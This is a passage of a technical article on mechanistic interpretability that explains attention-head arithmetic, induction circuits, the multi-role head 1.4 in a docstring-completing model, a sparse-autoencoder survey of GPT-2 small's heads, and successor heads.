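# Attention heads that do several jobs or only part of one, and the case for analysing transformers across layers

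## Attention heads, layers and what counts as a unit

A transformer is the type of neural network behind large language models such as the GPT and Claude families. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Attention carries information from one token to another, and transformers divide this work among many small components called attention heads, several of which run side by side in each layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who aim to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow, have mostly treated the head as their unit of analysis. They ask what a given head does, name it accordingly, and draw diagrams with heads as the boxes.

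Treating each attention head as a unit works well if each head does one job and does it alone, but many heads do not. Some heads do several unrelated jobs, and some jobs are shared by several heads, in one layer or in many. These two problems are easily confused, but they have different remedies. The arithmetic of an attention layer is enough to clear up some of the confusion.

### What a head computes

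GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that many interpretability studies use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in total. At every token position it keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers wrote. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries everything one layer passes to another.

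Meaning lies in directions and subspaces rather than in any of the 768 individual numbers. If the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the model's behaviour would not change. One layer can pass information to a much later one by writing it in a subspace that the layers in between do not touch.

Each transformer layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each attention head first determines which positions to read from, then what information to take from them.

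To settle where to look, the head computes a query of 64 numbers from the vector x_i at the position doing the looking, and a key of 64 numbers from the vector x_j at each position it could look at, which in GPT-2 means the same position or any earlier one. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. Both steps are linear, so one can fold the query and key matrices into a single matrix (leaving aside a constant factor, and a normalisation that the model applies before each read):

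score(i, j) = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ, where W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The score is bilinear in the vectors at the two positions, so doubling either vector doubles the score. A softmax function then turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add to one. The weights for all pairs of positions form the head's attention pattern, a square table A.

To retrieve information, the head computes a value vector of 64 numbers at every position, averages these vectors using the weights in A, and maps the average back up to 768 numbers. The matrices for the first and last steps combine into one, W_OV = W_V W_O. If X is the table whose rows are the stream vectors, the head adds A X W_OV to the stream. A mixes positions, and W_OV independently transforms content. W_QK is the core of the head's QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and W_OV is the core of its OV circuit, which determines what it moves.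 Both matrices are 768 × 768 but have rank at most 64, because the head's query, key and value vectors have only 64 numbers each.

The separation has a side effect, which Elhage and colleagues found in models with a single attention layer. Suppose a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and makes "mind" more likely, and also attends from "at" back to "keep" and makes "bay" more likely. It must then also raise the odds of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the OV circuit acts on "keep" alone, whichever word the head is attending from. Two heads, one for each phrase, could avoid this slight error, but one head for both uses less of the model's capacity. So even in the simplest models, heads and jobs may not match one to one.

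### A layer as a sum of heads

The usual description of an attention layer does not make the heads look very separate. It strings the twelve 64-number results together into one vector of 768 and multiplies that by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can cut this matrix into twelve blocks, one per head, and get the same answer by letting each head write to the stream on its own:

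attention output = Σ_h A^h X W_OV^h

All twelve heads in the layer take the same X as input, none depends on another's output, and their contributions add. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same sum in its study of GPT-2 small. This sum is probably the best argument for treating the head as a unit, since it gives every head its own term.

It also shows where the argument gives out. Suppose two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern A. Then

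A X W_OV¹ + A X W_OV² = A X (W_OV¹ + W_OV²)

and the pair is exactly equivalent to one head with that pattern and an OV matrix of rank up to 128 instead of 64. Nothing in the layer's output fixes which of the two did which part of the work. To see how much freedom this leaves, write the summed matrix as a 768 × 128 matrix times a 128 × 768 one. Slip any invertible 128 × 128 matrix between them, followed by its inverse, and the product stays the same. Now give the first 64 of the inner dimensions to one head and the rest to the other. Each choice of inserted matrix yields a new pair of heads, in general with different OV circuits, and every pair writes the same thing to the stream.

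Training does settle on one such pair, so each head has a definite OV matrix that a researcher can study. But if one head turns out to copy tense and the other grammatical number, that division may be an accident of training. Ablation (removing or replacing a component's output or attention pattern to measure what depends on it) would then measure how large a share the ablated head happened to get, rather than a function.

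When two heads have similar but unequal attention patterns, moving a matrix D from the second head's OV circuit to the first's changes the output by (A¹ − A²) X D. The change is small on text where the heads attend alike but may be large on other text, which is a problem for anyone who studies the two heads on a single kind of prompt. A head can also be split into smaller ones, since a head of rank 64 equals 64 heads of rank one that share its pattern. The sum over heads therefore gives no reason to prefer one size of unit over another.

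Two heads may share an attention pattern because each can move only 64 numbers from one position to another. Moving more from the same position requires another head with the same pattern, and Elhage and colleagues report that this sometimes happens. They also warn that reading weights off one head at a time can mislead, since a head may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens only because another head attends to the same token and already handles that pair.

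### Features, and the attention score in terms of them

If components are doubtful units, the obvious alternative is to describe what the stream contains. Much recent work does this with features, which are directions in the stream that each represent one recognisable property, such as "this token is a first name". A model seems to use far more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and researchers cannot find them by looking at the stream's 768 numbers one at a time.

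Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular tool for finding them. An SAE is a small network that takes in an activation vector and has to rebuild it as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list:

x ≈ b + Σ_a f_a d_a

The d_a are fixed directions, one per feature. The f_a give how strongly each feature is active on the input; they are never negative, and almost all are zero. The vector b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in the usual design, penalises feature activity. The average number of active features, called L0, measures how sparse the description is. Reconstruction is never perfect, so Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) include the remaining error as an explicit term in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. The larger this error is, the less reliable any conclusion drawn from the SAE.

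A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, again through a few active features. Its features therefore describe what the layer computes rather than what a vector contains. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders trained on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters performed at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Those transcoders were trained on MLPs, which process each position separately. An ordinary transcoder also reads and writes at a single position, so it does not cover attention, which moves information between positions. Several methods attempt something similar for attention, but Luger, Kamath and colleagues write in *HeadVis* (2026) that they do not yet know how to do for an attention layer what transcoders do for an MLP.

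Features do give a way into the QK circuit, though. Because the score is bilinear, putting a sum of features in place of each position's vector turns it into a sum of products:

score(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (d_a W_QK d_bᵀ) + terms for the constant and the error

Each product pairs a feature on the query side with a feature on the key side. The factor in brackets is fixed for a given head and pair of features, and measures how strongly the head favours attending from a position with feature a to a position with feature b. Only the activations f vary with the prompt. If 50 features are active at each of two positions, a single score splits into 2,500 products, and researchers hope that a few of them account for most of it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, rank the products by size to explain why a head attended where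 it did. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses a related method to split the scores into parts that come from identified features and a remainder, which quantifies how much is still unexplained.

The expansion explains attention scores, which the softmax then turns into attention by making positions compete. A head may therefore attend to a position mainly because all the others scored low, and Kamath and colleagues say they have no automatic way to find the products that lowered those scores. Many newer models also use rotary position encodings, which change the query and key transformations according to the tokens' positions, so position affects the score without being in the residual stream.

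Because the expansion is a sum, one head's score can contain several strong, unrelated products, and the same pair of features can contribute to the scores of several heads. The algebra therefore does not require one head per kind of match.

### How heads in different layers combine

Heads in the same layer work independently, and their outputs are added together. Heads in different layers can build on each other, because a later head reads the residual stream after earlier heads have written to it. This is called composition, and the induction head is the standard example. After a sequence A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A back to B and predicts that B will follow again. Elhage and colleagues show such heads operating on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where the name Dursley recurs and takes up more than one token. If the tokens are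 "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head at the second "D" attends back to the first "urs" and predicts that "urs" will come next.

The head has to find "urs". Its query can contain "the current token is D", but "urs" looks nothing like "D". A head in the first layer cannot solve this problem, because each key it reads depends only on a token and its position, not on the token's neighbours.

With two layers the model can prepare the ground. In the first layer a previous-token head, one that attends mainly to the token just before the current one, attends from "urs" to "D" and writes into the stream at "urs" a vector that amounts to "preceded by D". If it attends to nothing else, the stream at "urs" becomes x_urs + x_D W_OV^prev. In the second layer the induction head forms its query from the second "D", and its score for "urs" has two parts:

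x_D W_QK x_ursᵀ + x_D W_QK (x_D W_OV^prev)ᵀ

The left-hand part compares "D" with "urs", which does not help find repetitions. The right-hand part compares "D" with the copy of "D" that the previous-token head left at "urs", and training can shape the matrices so that this part is large whenever the two tokens match. The induction head then attends to "urs", and its OV circuit uses the information there to raise the logit for "urs".

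Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the same mechanism in terms of features. For any feature X, a previous-token head turns X into prev(X), a feature meaning "the previous token had X". The induction head's QK circuit matches X on the query side with prev(X) on the key side, and its OV circuit turns X into say(X), a feature that pushes the model to output X.

Elhage and colleagues checked the account in a two-layer model without MLPs. They fed it random tokens repeated three times, so that the ordinary statistics of language could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy. They also examined the eigenvalues of the heads' matrices. Copying and matching both require a matrix that maps each token to itself, whose eigenvalues should be mostly positive, and in the induction heads they were. They caution that positive eigenvalues show copying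 on average but do not prove it. They later corrected their diagram of which heads compose with which, because a software bug had distorted it. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. A pair of heads is therefore the minimal circuit for induction, but trained models often do something more elaborate.

The example uses K-composition, in which the earlier head changes the later head's keys. In Q-composition it changes the queries, and in V-composition it changes the values. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look directly for this communication between heads, in the form of low-dimensional features that pass through tokens and cause heads to attend where they do.

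V-composition comes nearest to producing a new unit out of two old ones. If head 2 moves what head 1 has already moved, the result is (A² A¹) X (W_OV¹ W_OV²), which has the form of a single head with its own pattern and its own OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. GPT-2 small has 144 actual heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each a possible virtual head. To find out whether virtual heads matter, the researchers saved a small model's attention patterns and ran it again with the patterns held fixed, letting information pass through at most one head, then at most two, and so on, and compared the losses. In their two-layer model the virtual heads contributed little. They speculated that virtual heads would contribute more in larger models.

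### How the head became the default unit

Researchers have concentrated on heads partly for historical reasons. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, recounts that Clark and others found in 2019 that single heads in BERT, an early language model from Google, tracked particular grammatical relations. One head attended from verbs to their direct objects and another from nouns to their determiners, with over 75% accuracy. Researchers can also view an attention pattern as a picture with tokens along both sides, and nothing comparable exists for a direction in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues say they concentrated on heads because they made much more early progress with them than with MLP neurons.

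The other reason is that heads are easy to remove. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour, and the nodes in their diagrams are heads. They note that this is coarser than an earlier definition in which the nodes were features. But anyone can find the heads in the code, whereas researchers have to discover the features first and may disagree about them.

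This shows that heads are convenient units, but not that they are good ones. A good unit should have a role that can be described briefly, and the description should hold on all the text the model processes, not only on the prompts used to find the unit. Removing the unit should remove that role and little else. The unit should also be sufficient for the role, meaning that the model can still perform it when the other candidate units are removed.

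Wang and colleagues test whether a circuit performs the task as well as the whole model does (faithfulness), contains every node the model uses for it (completeness) and contains no irrelevant nodes (minimality). These tests evaluate a set of heads on one task. A circuit could pass all of them even if every head in it did something else entirely on other text, so success with circuits is weaker evidence about individual heads than one might think.

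Ablating a head also requires choosing what to replace its output with. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary, and later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they substituted the head's average output over similar sentences with other names. This removes whatever varies between those sentences and keeps whatever they share. Conclusions about what a head does therefore depend partly on which sentences the researchers average.

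*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, rejects neurons, heads and layers as the natural parts of a network. It holds that interpreting single heads works no better than interpreting single neurons, because heads too have several unrelated functions, and that whole layers are too coarse. It also suggests that some representations may span several layers. For its claim about heads, the review relies on one 2023 study of a small model that completes docstrings (the descriptions programmers attach to functions), which is narrow evidence for a general conclusion. Kissane and colleagues reached a similar view after studying GPT-2 small and called for "alternative units of analysis". Luger and colleagues now describe the study of heads as a stand-in for the study of "attentional features", the hypothetical proper units of an attention layer. Each feature would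 be one behaviour, regardless of which heads implement it.

### Three claims to keep apart

"The head is the wrong unit" can mean at least three things:

1. One head does several things.
2. One computation is split among the heads of a layer.
3. Some computations can be understood only by looking at several layers together.

A head that performs two or more unrelated functions in different contexts is polysemantic. If this were the only problem, we could solve it without considering other heads, by dividing the head into parts, each with its own QK and OV circuit, and checking that together they reproduce the original. Luger and colleagues make this point by comparing heads with neurons. A neuron in an MLP writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers can only distinguish them by using other neurons. A head can write along as many as 64 independent directions, so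 it can put unrelated results in different directions, and later layers can read them separately without using any other head. A head's polysemanticity is therefore not evidence that its functions are also spread across other heads.

When a computation is split among heads in the same layer, the unit of analysis should instead be larger than a head, but it need not be larger than a layer. These heads read the same stream and their outputs add, so one can study them as a group and ignore the rest of the model. The simplest case is the two heads with identical patterns, which can be merged.

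Attention superposition is the stronger idea that a layer carries out more attention behaviours than it has heads, by spreading the behaviours over shared heads. Merging heads does not help then, because each head belongs to several groups at once. Researchers have built small models with known rules in which this happens. Some authors use the term more broadly for any behaviour spread across heads, which includes two heads sharing one job even when there is no shortage of heads.

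The claim that a unit can span layers is the most ambitious and the easiest to think one has proved. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, rightly lists spread across the heads of a layer and spread across layers as separate questions, since evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Showing that heads in different layers compose does not establish the claim either. The induction circuit needs two layers, and Elhage and colleagues stress that a researcher who looked only at the previous-token head would miss what it is for. One therefore has to trace information from layer to layer. But each of the two heads still has a short description of its own, and the account of induction consists of those two descriptions and the link between them. A unit that spans layers would be justified only where the pieces in each layer make no sense separately, or where one joint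 description of several layers is markedly simpler than a separate description of each.

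## One head with two jobs in a docstring-completing model

Docstrings, the descriptions inside Python functions, often give each argument its own line, starting with ":param" and the argument's name. If a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, in that order, and the docstring has already described load and size, the word after the next ":param" should be files. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) worked out much of how a small language model makes this prediction. One attention head appears twice in their diagram, apparently doing a different job each time.

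The model has four attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, trained it on 22 billion tokens of ordinary text and Python code. Without MLPs, only attention heads can change the stream, so few models are better suited to being explained head by head.

Heimersheim and Janiak chose the task because the model got it right about 75% of the time, while a similar three-layer model could not do it. A model could find the right answer in at least two ways. It could count lines and give the third argument on the third line, or it could take the name from the line above, find it in the function's definition, and give the name that follows it. Heimersheim and Janiak are "quite certain" that the model does both to some degree. To isolate the lookup method, they added extra arguments to the definition so that counting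 gave the wrong answer. On these prompts the model still picked the right name 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

### Following B through the layers

The three names, labelled A, B and C here, appear in that order in the definition, among other names. The docstring has a line for A and a line for B. The last token of the prompt is a third ":param", after which the model has to produce C.

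Heimersheim and Janiak traced the computation with activation patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced one activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, where random words stood in for some of the names. If that activation carried needed information about those names, the logit for C fell relative to the highest logit of any wrong name. Patching the residual stream at every layer and position shows where the information is, and patching every head's output at every position shows which heads moved it there.

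When random words replaced A and B in the definition, the position that mattered was B going into layer 1, mostly the comma after B going into layer 2, and C going into layer 3. (Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 1.4 is in the second layer.) Patching heads identified head 1.4, which attends from the comma to B and writes information about B at the comma, and head 2.0, which attends from C to the comma and copies that information to C. Heimersheim and Janiak call both heads fuzzy previous-token heads because they spread their attention over the last few tokens. By the time layer 3 runs, the stream at C contains a vector that amounts to "B came shortly before".

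Replacing the names in the docstring showed that only B mattered there, and that its information took a shorter route, moving directly from B's line to the final ":param" in layer 1. Head 1.4 moved this information too, but here it acted as an induction head. The current token is ":param", and an earlier ":param" came just before B, so the head attends to B. Heimersheim and Janiak think head 0.2 is the previous-token head that makes this possible, though they are less confident about that.

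Replacing C itself showed that the model reads C from the definition only in layer 3, through heads 3.0 and 3.6. From the final ":param", both heads attend to all the argument names, but about twice as strongly to C as to the others, and they copy the names they attend to into the output.

They can pick out C because B's identity has by now reached both ends of the comparison. The final position holds a copy of B from the docstring, and C's position holds a copy of B from the definition. If x_B is B's starting vector, the part of head 3.0's attention score that favours C is roughly

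(x_B W_OV^1.4) W_QK^3.0 (x_B W_OV^1.4 W_OV^2.0)ᵀ

Head 1.4's OV matrix appears directly in the query and, by way of head 2.0, in the key. The formula is an idealisation, because Heimersheim and Janiak inferred these links from patching and attention patterns and did not test each connection. But it shows that head 1.4 supplies only an intermediate step each time. On this task the head moves B, which would be a wrong answer, and this helps only because the heads in layer 3 compare the two copies.

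### What changes the head's behaviour

A head that acts at two positions may be doing the same thing at both. In a list such as "A, B, C", the token after the first comma is B, so an induction head at the second comma would attend to B, just as a previous-token head would. Heimersheim and Janiak saw that their patching results could not rule out this possibility.

Heimersheim and Janiak therefore built short prompts to distinguish the two behaviours. Each consists of a special token, three different words and the same special token again. From the final token, a pure induction head should attend to the first of the three words, because that word followed the earlier copy of the special token, while a pure previous-token head should attend to the third. Head 1.4 behaved like an induction head when the special token was ":param" or a newline followed by six spaces, which does a similar job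 in another docstring style. With a comma, it attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon" or "oil", it attended only to the marker that begins every prompt. Softmax forces a head to attend to something, and they take attention to this marker to mean that the head is inactive.

Heimersheim and Janiak doubt that the current token alone determines which job the head does. When they kept the comma as the special token and replaced the third word with an equals sign, the head seemed to go back to induction. They suggest that this helps with default values, as in "size=None, files=...", where the token just before the comma is None and the head has to attend further back to find the argument's name. The head's behaviour therefore seems to depend on the wider context, so earlier heads probably contribute to it.

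Another experiment shows that head 1.4 depends on an earlier head, 0.4. Both A and B follow a ":param" in the docstring, so plain induction would attend to them equally, yet head 1.4 attends much more to B, the more recent. Swapping the position information in the embeddings of A and B barely changed this difference, but swapping head 0.4's attention pattern at those two positions reversed it. Head 0.4 gives every earlier token about the same score, so the share of its attention on the start-of-prompt marker shrinks as the text goes on. Head 1.4 appears to use that share as a rough measure of position to find the latest line.

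Finding the double role depended on patching each position separately. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) studied the same task with an algorithm that removes connections between heads one at a time and keeps those that matter. It recovered heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 without human guidance, though Heimersheim was a co-author, so this was not a fully independent check. To save computing time, the algorithm treated each head as one object across all positions, so its output, like the usual circuit diagram with one box per head, could not show that head 1.4 has two functions.

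### How much of the task the circuit explains

Heimersheim and Janiak tested their circuit by keeping eight heads (the ones above, plus head 1.2 in a supporting role) and replacing the outputs of all the others with values from corrupted prompts. The model then chose the right name 42% of the time, which they describe as recovering up to half of its performance. The exact share depends on the comparison. Guessing would give 17% and the intact model scores 56%, so the circuit recovers 64% of the intact model's improvement over guessing. But removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raised its score to 72%, and the circuit recovers only 45% of that larger improvement. Adding heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 to the circuit brought it to 58%, so these heads also contribute, although their explanation leaves them out.

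The eight heads did worse at the task when limited to the connections proposed between them. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed these 37 connections, which Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed but lacked the software to test. In the full model, C's logit exceeded that of the best wrong name by 0.48 on average. With all connections among the eight heads intact, the difference was −0.62, and with only the 37 it was −1.6, so a wrong name usually had the higher logit. The automated search found a set of 98 connections that reached 0.32. The main route may still be right, but a model with only that route would do the task badly.

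*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six published circuits, including the docstring circuit. The docstring circuit passed the test for having no unnecessary connections and was more faithful to the model than random circuits containing 30% of the model. It failed the tests of whether it performs as well as the full model and whether removing it leaves the rest of the model with no information about the task.

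Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the circuit's score depends heavily on how one ablates everything else and varies a lot from prompt to prompt. The score also dropped when they kept the circuit's heads active only at the positions Heimersheim and Janiak had specified, which suggests that these heads contribute significantly at other positions too.

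The evidence that head 1.4 attends differently at the comma and at ":param" still stands, but we can be less sure we know everything the head contributes, even on docstrings. It could have more than two jobs if its output matters at other positions.

### Head 1.4 on ordinary text

Later in 2023, Janiak and co-authors examined the head on 5,000 prompts drawn at random from the model's training data, a mixture of web text and code. They collected about 5 million rows of its attention pattern, one for each attending position. They classified each row as attention to a few previous tokens, inactivity, or a mixture of previous-token attention and induction if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row. They labelled all other rows unknown.

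Previous-token attention was the most common, followed by inactivity and unknown. The unknown share was large. When the current token was a newline followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows fitted no category. Many of these seemed to share a pattern in which the head attends from one newline back to an earlier newline with deeper indentation. Others had different patterns, such as attention from the word "width" to recent arithmetic operators. The pattern could also vary for the same current token, which supports the earlier doubt about the short prompts.

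To test whether the model uses these behaviours, Janiak and co-authors wrote a template for each of three of them and generated prompts from the templates. At one position at a time, they replaced head 1.4's attention pattern with one that attends only to the start-of-prompt marker. This puts the head in what looks like its resting state and leaves every other head in place. The table gives the effect of this ablation at the position where the head showed each behaviour.

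| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct token ranked first: intact → ablated | Mean probability of correct token: intact → ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Fuzzy previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Ablating the head at any other position made little difference. In the previous-token case, the probability of the correct token fell by more than half, the largest absolute drop of the three, though the rankings changed only mildly. On these prompts, at least, no other head makes up for the loss of head 1.4.

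The experiment is biased because Janiak and co-authors wrote the templates to bring out each behaviour and chose cases with an obvious next token. The results show that the model can depend heavily on each behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary text, where the correct token is rarely so obvious. The induction set's 120 prompts also have limited variety, because they use only three pairs of attended and predicted tokens.

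Head 1.4 is probably not unusual in having several jobs, since Kissane and colleagues later estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. A toy model may still be a poor guide to larger ones. Janiak and co-authors believe that training favours giving one head many purposes because this saves parameters, and a model with only 32 heads has a greater need to save them than one with thousands. But the same pressure could exist at any size if larger models have more to do.

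### Could one description cover the behaviours?

Head 1.4 is polysemantic only if its functions are unrelated, and on docstrings it isn't clear that they are. At a comma in the definition, the head fetches the name of the argument that has just ended. At ":param" it fetches the name from the latest line of the docstring. The odd case with the equals sign fits too, because induction finds the name when a default value follows it. All three could be described as fetching the most recent argument name, in which case "previous-token" and "induction" would be two ways of doing one job.

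This description doesn't fit the rest of the data, because newlines with deeper indentation and arithmetic operators are not argument names. A broader one, such as "attend to a recent token that helps with what comes next", would fit a great many heads and would not predict where this one will attend. Nobody has offered a general description that predicts the switch caused by the equals sign and explains a good part of the 87% of rows that the existing categories miss. Still, so many unclassified rows might mean either that the head has further jobs or that the categories divide a single behaviour wrongly.

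The OV circuit may offer the best case for treating head 1.4's jobs as one. In both docstring roles the head copies the identity of the token it attends to, and the score formula above needs only one OV matrix for this. The head could therefore move the same kind of information in each role while attending to different places. Whether this holds for indentation is unknown, because the ablations tested where the head attended, not what it copied.

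The two docstring behaviours differ in what they require of the QK circuit. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their attention departs from what token types alone would predict. Three induction heads rank in the top twenty, while the previous-token heads that feed them rank near the bottom. Head 1.4 combines behaviours from opposite ends of this scale, so a single average for the head would not describe either behaviour.

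Janiak and co-authors say they made no meaningful progress on explaining how the head switches between its jobs. The bilinear attention score could allow such switching. A comma's query could favour nearby positions, while the query of ":param" favours tokens that follow another ":param". When neither preference is strong, the head would attend to the start marker by default. The equals-sign case would need an earlier head to record at the comma that an equals sign came just before it. This guess fits the short prompts, and one could test it by breaking the score into feature pairs.

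### Naming a head after one task

Heimersheim and Janiak would have called head 1.4 a previous-token head if they had studied only the definition, and an induction head if they had studied only the docstring. Good patching evidence would have supported either label, but neither would have suggested that the head responds to indentation. Janiak and co-authors warn that researchers often label heads based on their behaviour on one narrow task. An exception they cite is *Copy Suppression*, in which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) set out to understand a single head comprehensively.

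Researchers still label heads this way despite the warning. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects that the field gives heads discrete names and lists them as if in a dictionary, which hides how heads relate to one another and fails when a head has several functions. A safer label would include the text where the behaviour was observed, such as "acts as an induction head at ':param' in docstrings". A broader name needs evidence from a broad sample of text, and even then much of a head's behaviour can remain unnamed, as the 5 million rows for head 1.4 show.

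## A survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small

Heimersheim and Janiak came across head 1.4 while studying a single task. To learn how common such heads are, someone has to examine every head in a model without choosing a task first. Kissane and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small in 2024 and estimated that about 90% of its heads do at least two different things. GPT-2 small has roughly 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The method still matters because anyone surveying a larger model has to solve the same problems.

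### Crediting features to heads

The survey uses SAEs, one for each layer, trained on the 768-number vector that joins the outputs of the layer's twelve heads. Kissane and colleagues trained on the whole layer rather than one head at a time so that the SAE could also find features that several heads write jointly. They took the vector before the layer's output matrix mixes it, when each block of 64 numbers still comes from a single head.

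A feature's direction d_i, which the SAE stores in its decoder weights, therefore splits into twelve slices, one per head. The share of feature i credited to head k is the length of that head's slice divided by the summed lengths of all twelve:

h(i, k) = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖

If only one head writes a feature, that head gets a share of 1. If all twelve write it equally, each gets 1/12.

This measure is rough because it doesn't account for how often the feature is active and depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but doubles the head's 64 numbers and so inflates its slices. An alternative is to measure how much each head contributes to a feature's activation on real text. The two rankings mostly agree, but they pick out different features for a few heads, such as 8.5.

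The SAEs were decent but far from perfect. Most had 24,576 features, and those for layers 5 and 7 had twice as many. An average of 3 to 21 features were active at once, depending on the layer. To test accuracy, Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the damage with that of deleting the output. The reconstructions avoided between 76% and 99% of the damage caused by deletion. Two of the researchers rated 30 random features per layer and found a clear interpretation for 80% of them overall, but for only 60% in layer 8.

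### Ten features per head

For each head, one researcher inspected the ten features with the highest shares. He looked at the passages that activated each feature most strongly, the tokens it made more likely, and the earlier tokens the heads had drawn the information from. He then judged whether the ten features had something in common.

| Judgement on the top ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
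|---|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

The 14 heads in the first row are the candidates for having only one role each. They include head 4.11, a previous-token head; head 6.9, an induction head; and head 8.1, which copies prepositions from earlier in the text. The estimate of 90% comes from counting the other 130 heads as having several roles. It falls to 85% if the eight heads with minor exceptions are also counted as having one role.

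The features also roughly showed how the layers differ. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly responded to single tokens, pairs of tokens and other local syntax. From layer 4 the features became more abstract, and by layers 7 to 9 some heads were associated with phrases of justification ("which", "because") or with relations of time and distance. In the last layer, the features were again mostly about grammatical adjustments.

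Because everything so far depends on the SAEs, Kissane and colleagues checked one head, 10.2, without them. Its top features suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and predicts the jumble of characters at the end of a web link, for instance after "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote a synthetic dataset for each job, ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time, and measured how much the model's loss rose. Ablating 10.2 raised the loss most on both datasets.

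That is good evidence that head 10.2 matters for two tasks with little in common. Copying a digit requires finding a particular earlier token, whereas the characters in a new link are close to random and there is usually nothing to copy. But this is one head out of 130, and the researchers picked it because its features already looked like two clean groups, so the check supports the method more than the percentage.

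### Two induction heads that looked redundant

Models tend to have more induction heads than they seem to need. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5 alone, heads 5.1 and 5.5, which appear to do the same job, but the top features of head 5.1 suggested a difference. These features responded mainly where at least two tokens in a row had matched earlier text. Given "A B C … A B", head 5.1 predicts C, but it may not do so when only B matches.

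Kissane and colleagues tested this with random repeated tokens, again without SAEs. They measured how much attention each head paid to the token that induction would pick. Head 5.5's attention was already about 0.7 when only one token matched. Head 5.1's was below 0.3 with one matching token and rose above 0.7 with longer matches. They then took examples of longer matches from OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data, and replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

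So the two heads differ in a way that the label "induction head" doesn't capture, and some of their apparent redundancy is specialisation. They are still redundant on long repeats, because both attend to the same place when two or more tokens match. Not every model divides the job this way. In earlier work on a two-layer model, both induction heads attended more strongly to longer matches.

### A successor head that also completes acronyms

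Larger models provide a better-documented case of one head with two jobs. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues describe heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". Their test uses only the model's weights. They pass a token's embedding through the first MLP, then through the head's OV matrix, and check which tokens the result would make more likely. The head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. A successor head passes for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, including numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though not in every model they tried.

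They studied one of these heads, 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B, on 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of training text. At every position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average, then used fixed rules to classify the cases where this made the prediction worse. A case counted as succession if the correct next token was the successor of one of the five tokens the head attended to most. It counted as an acronym if the correct token was an acronym whose last letter began the word the head attended to most, as when the head attends most to "Defense" and the answer is "OSD".

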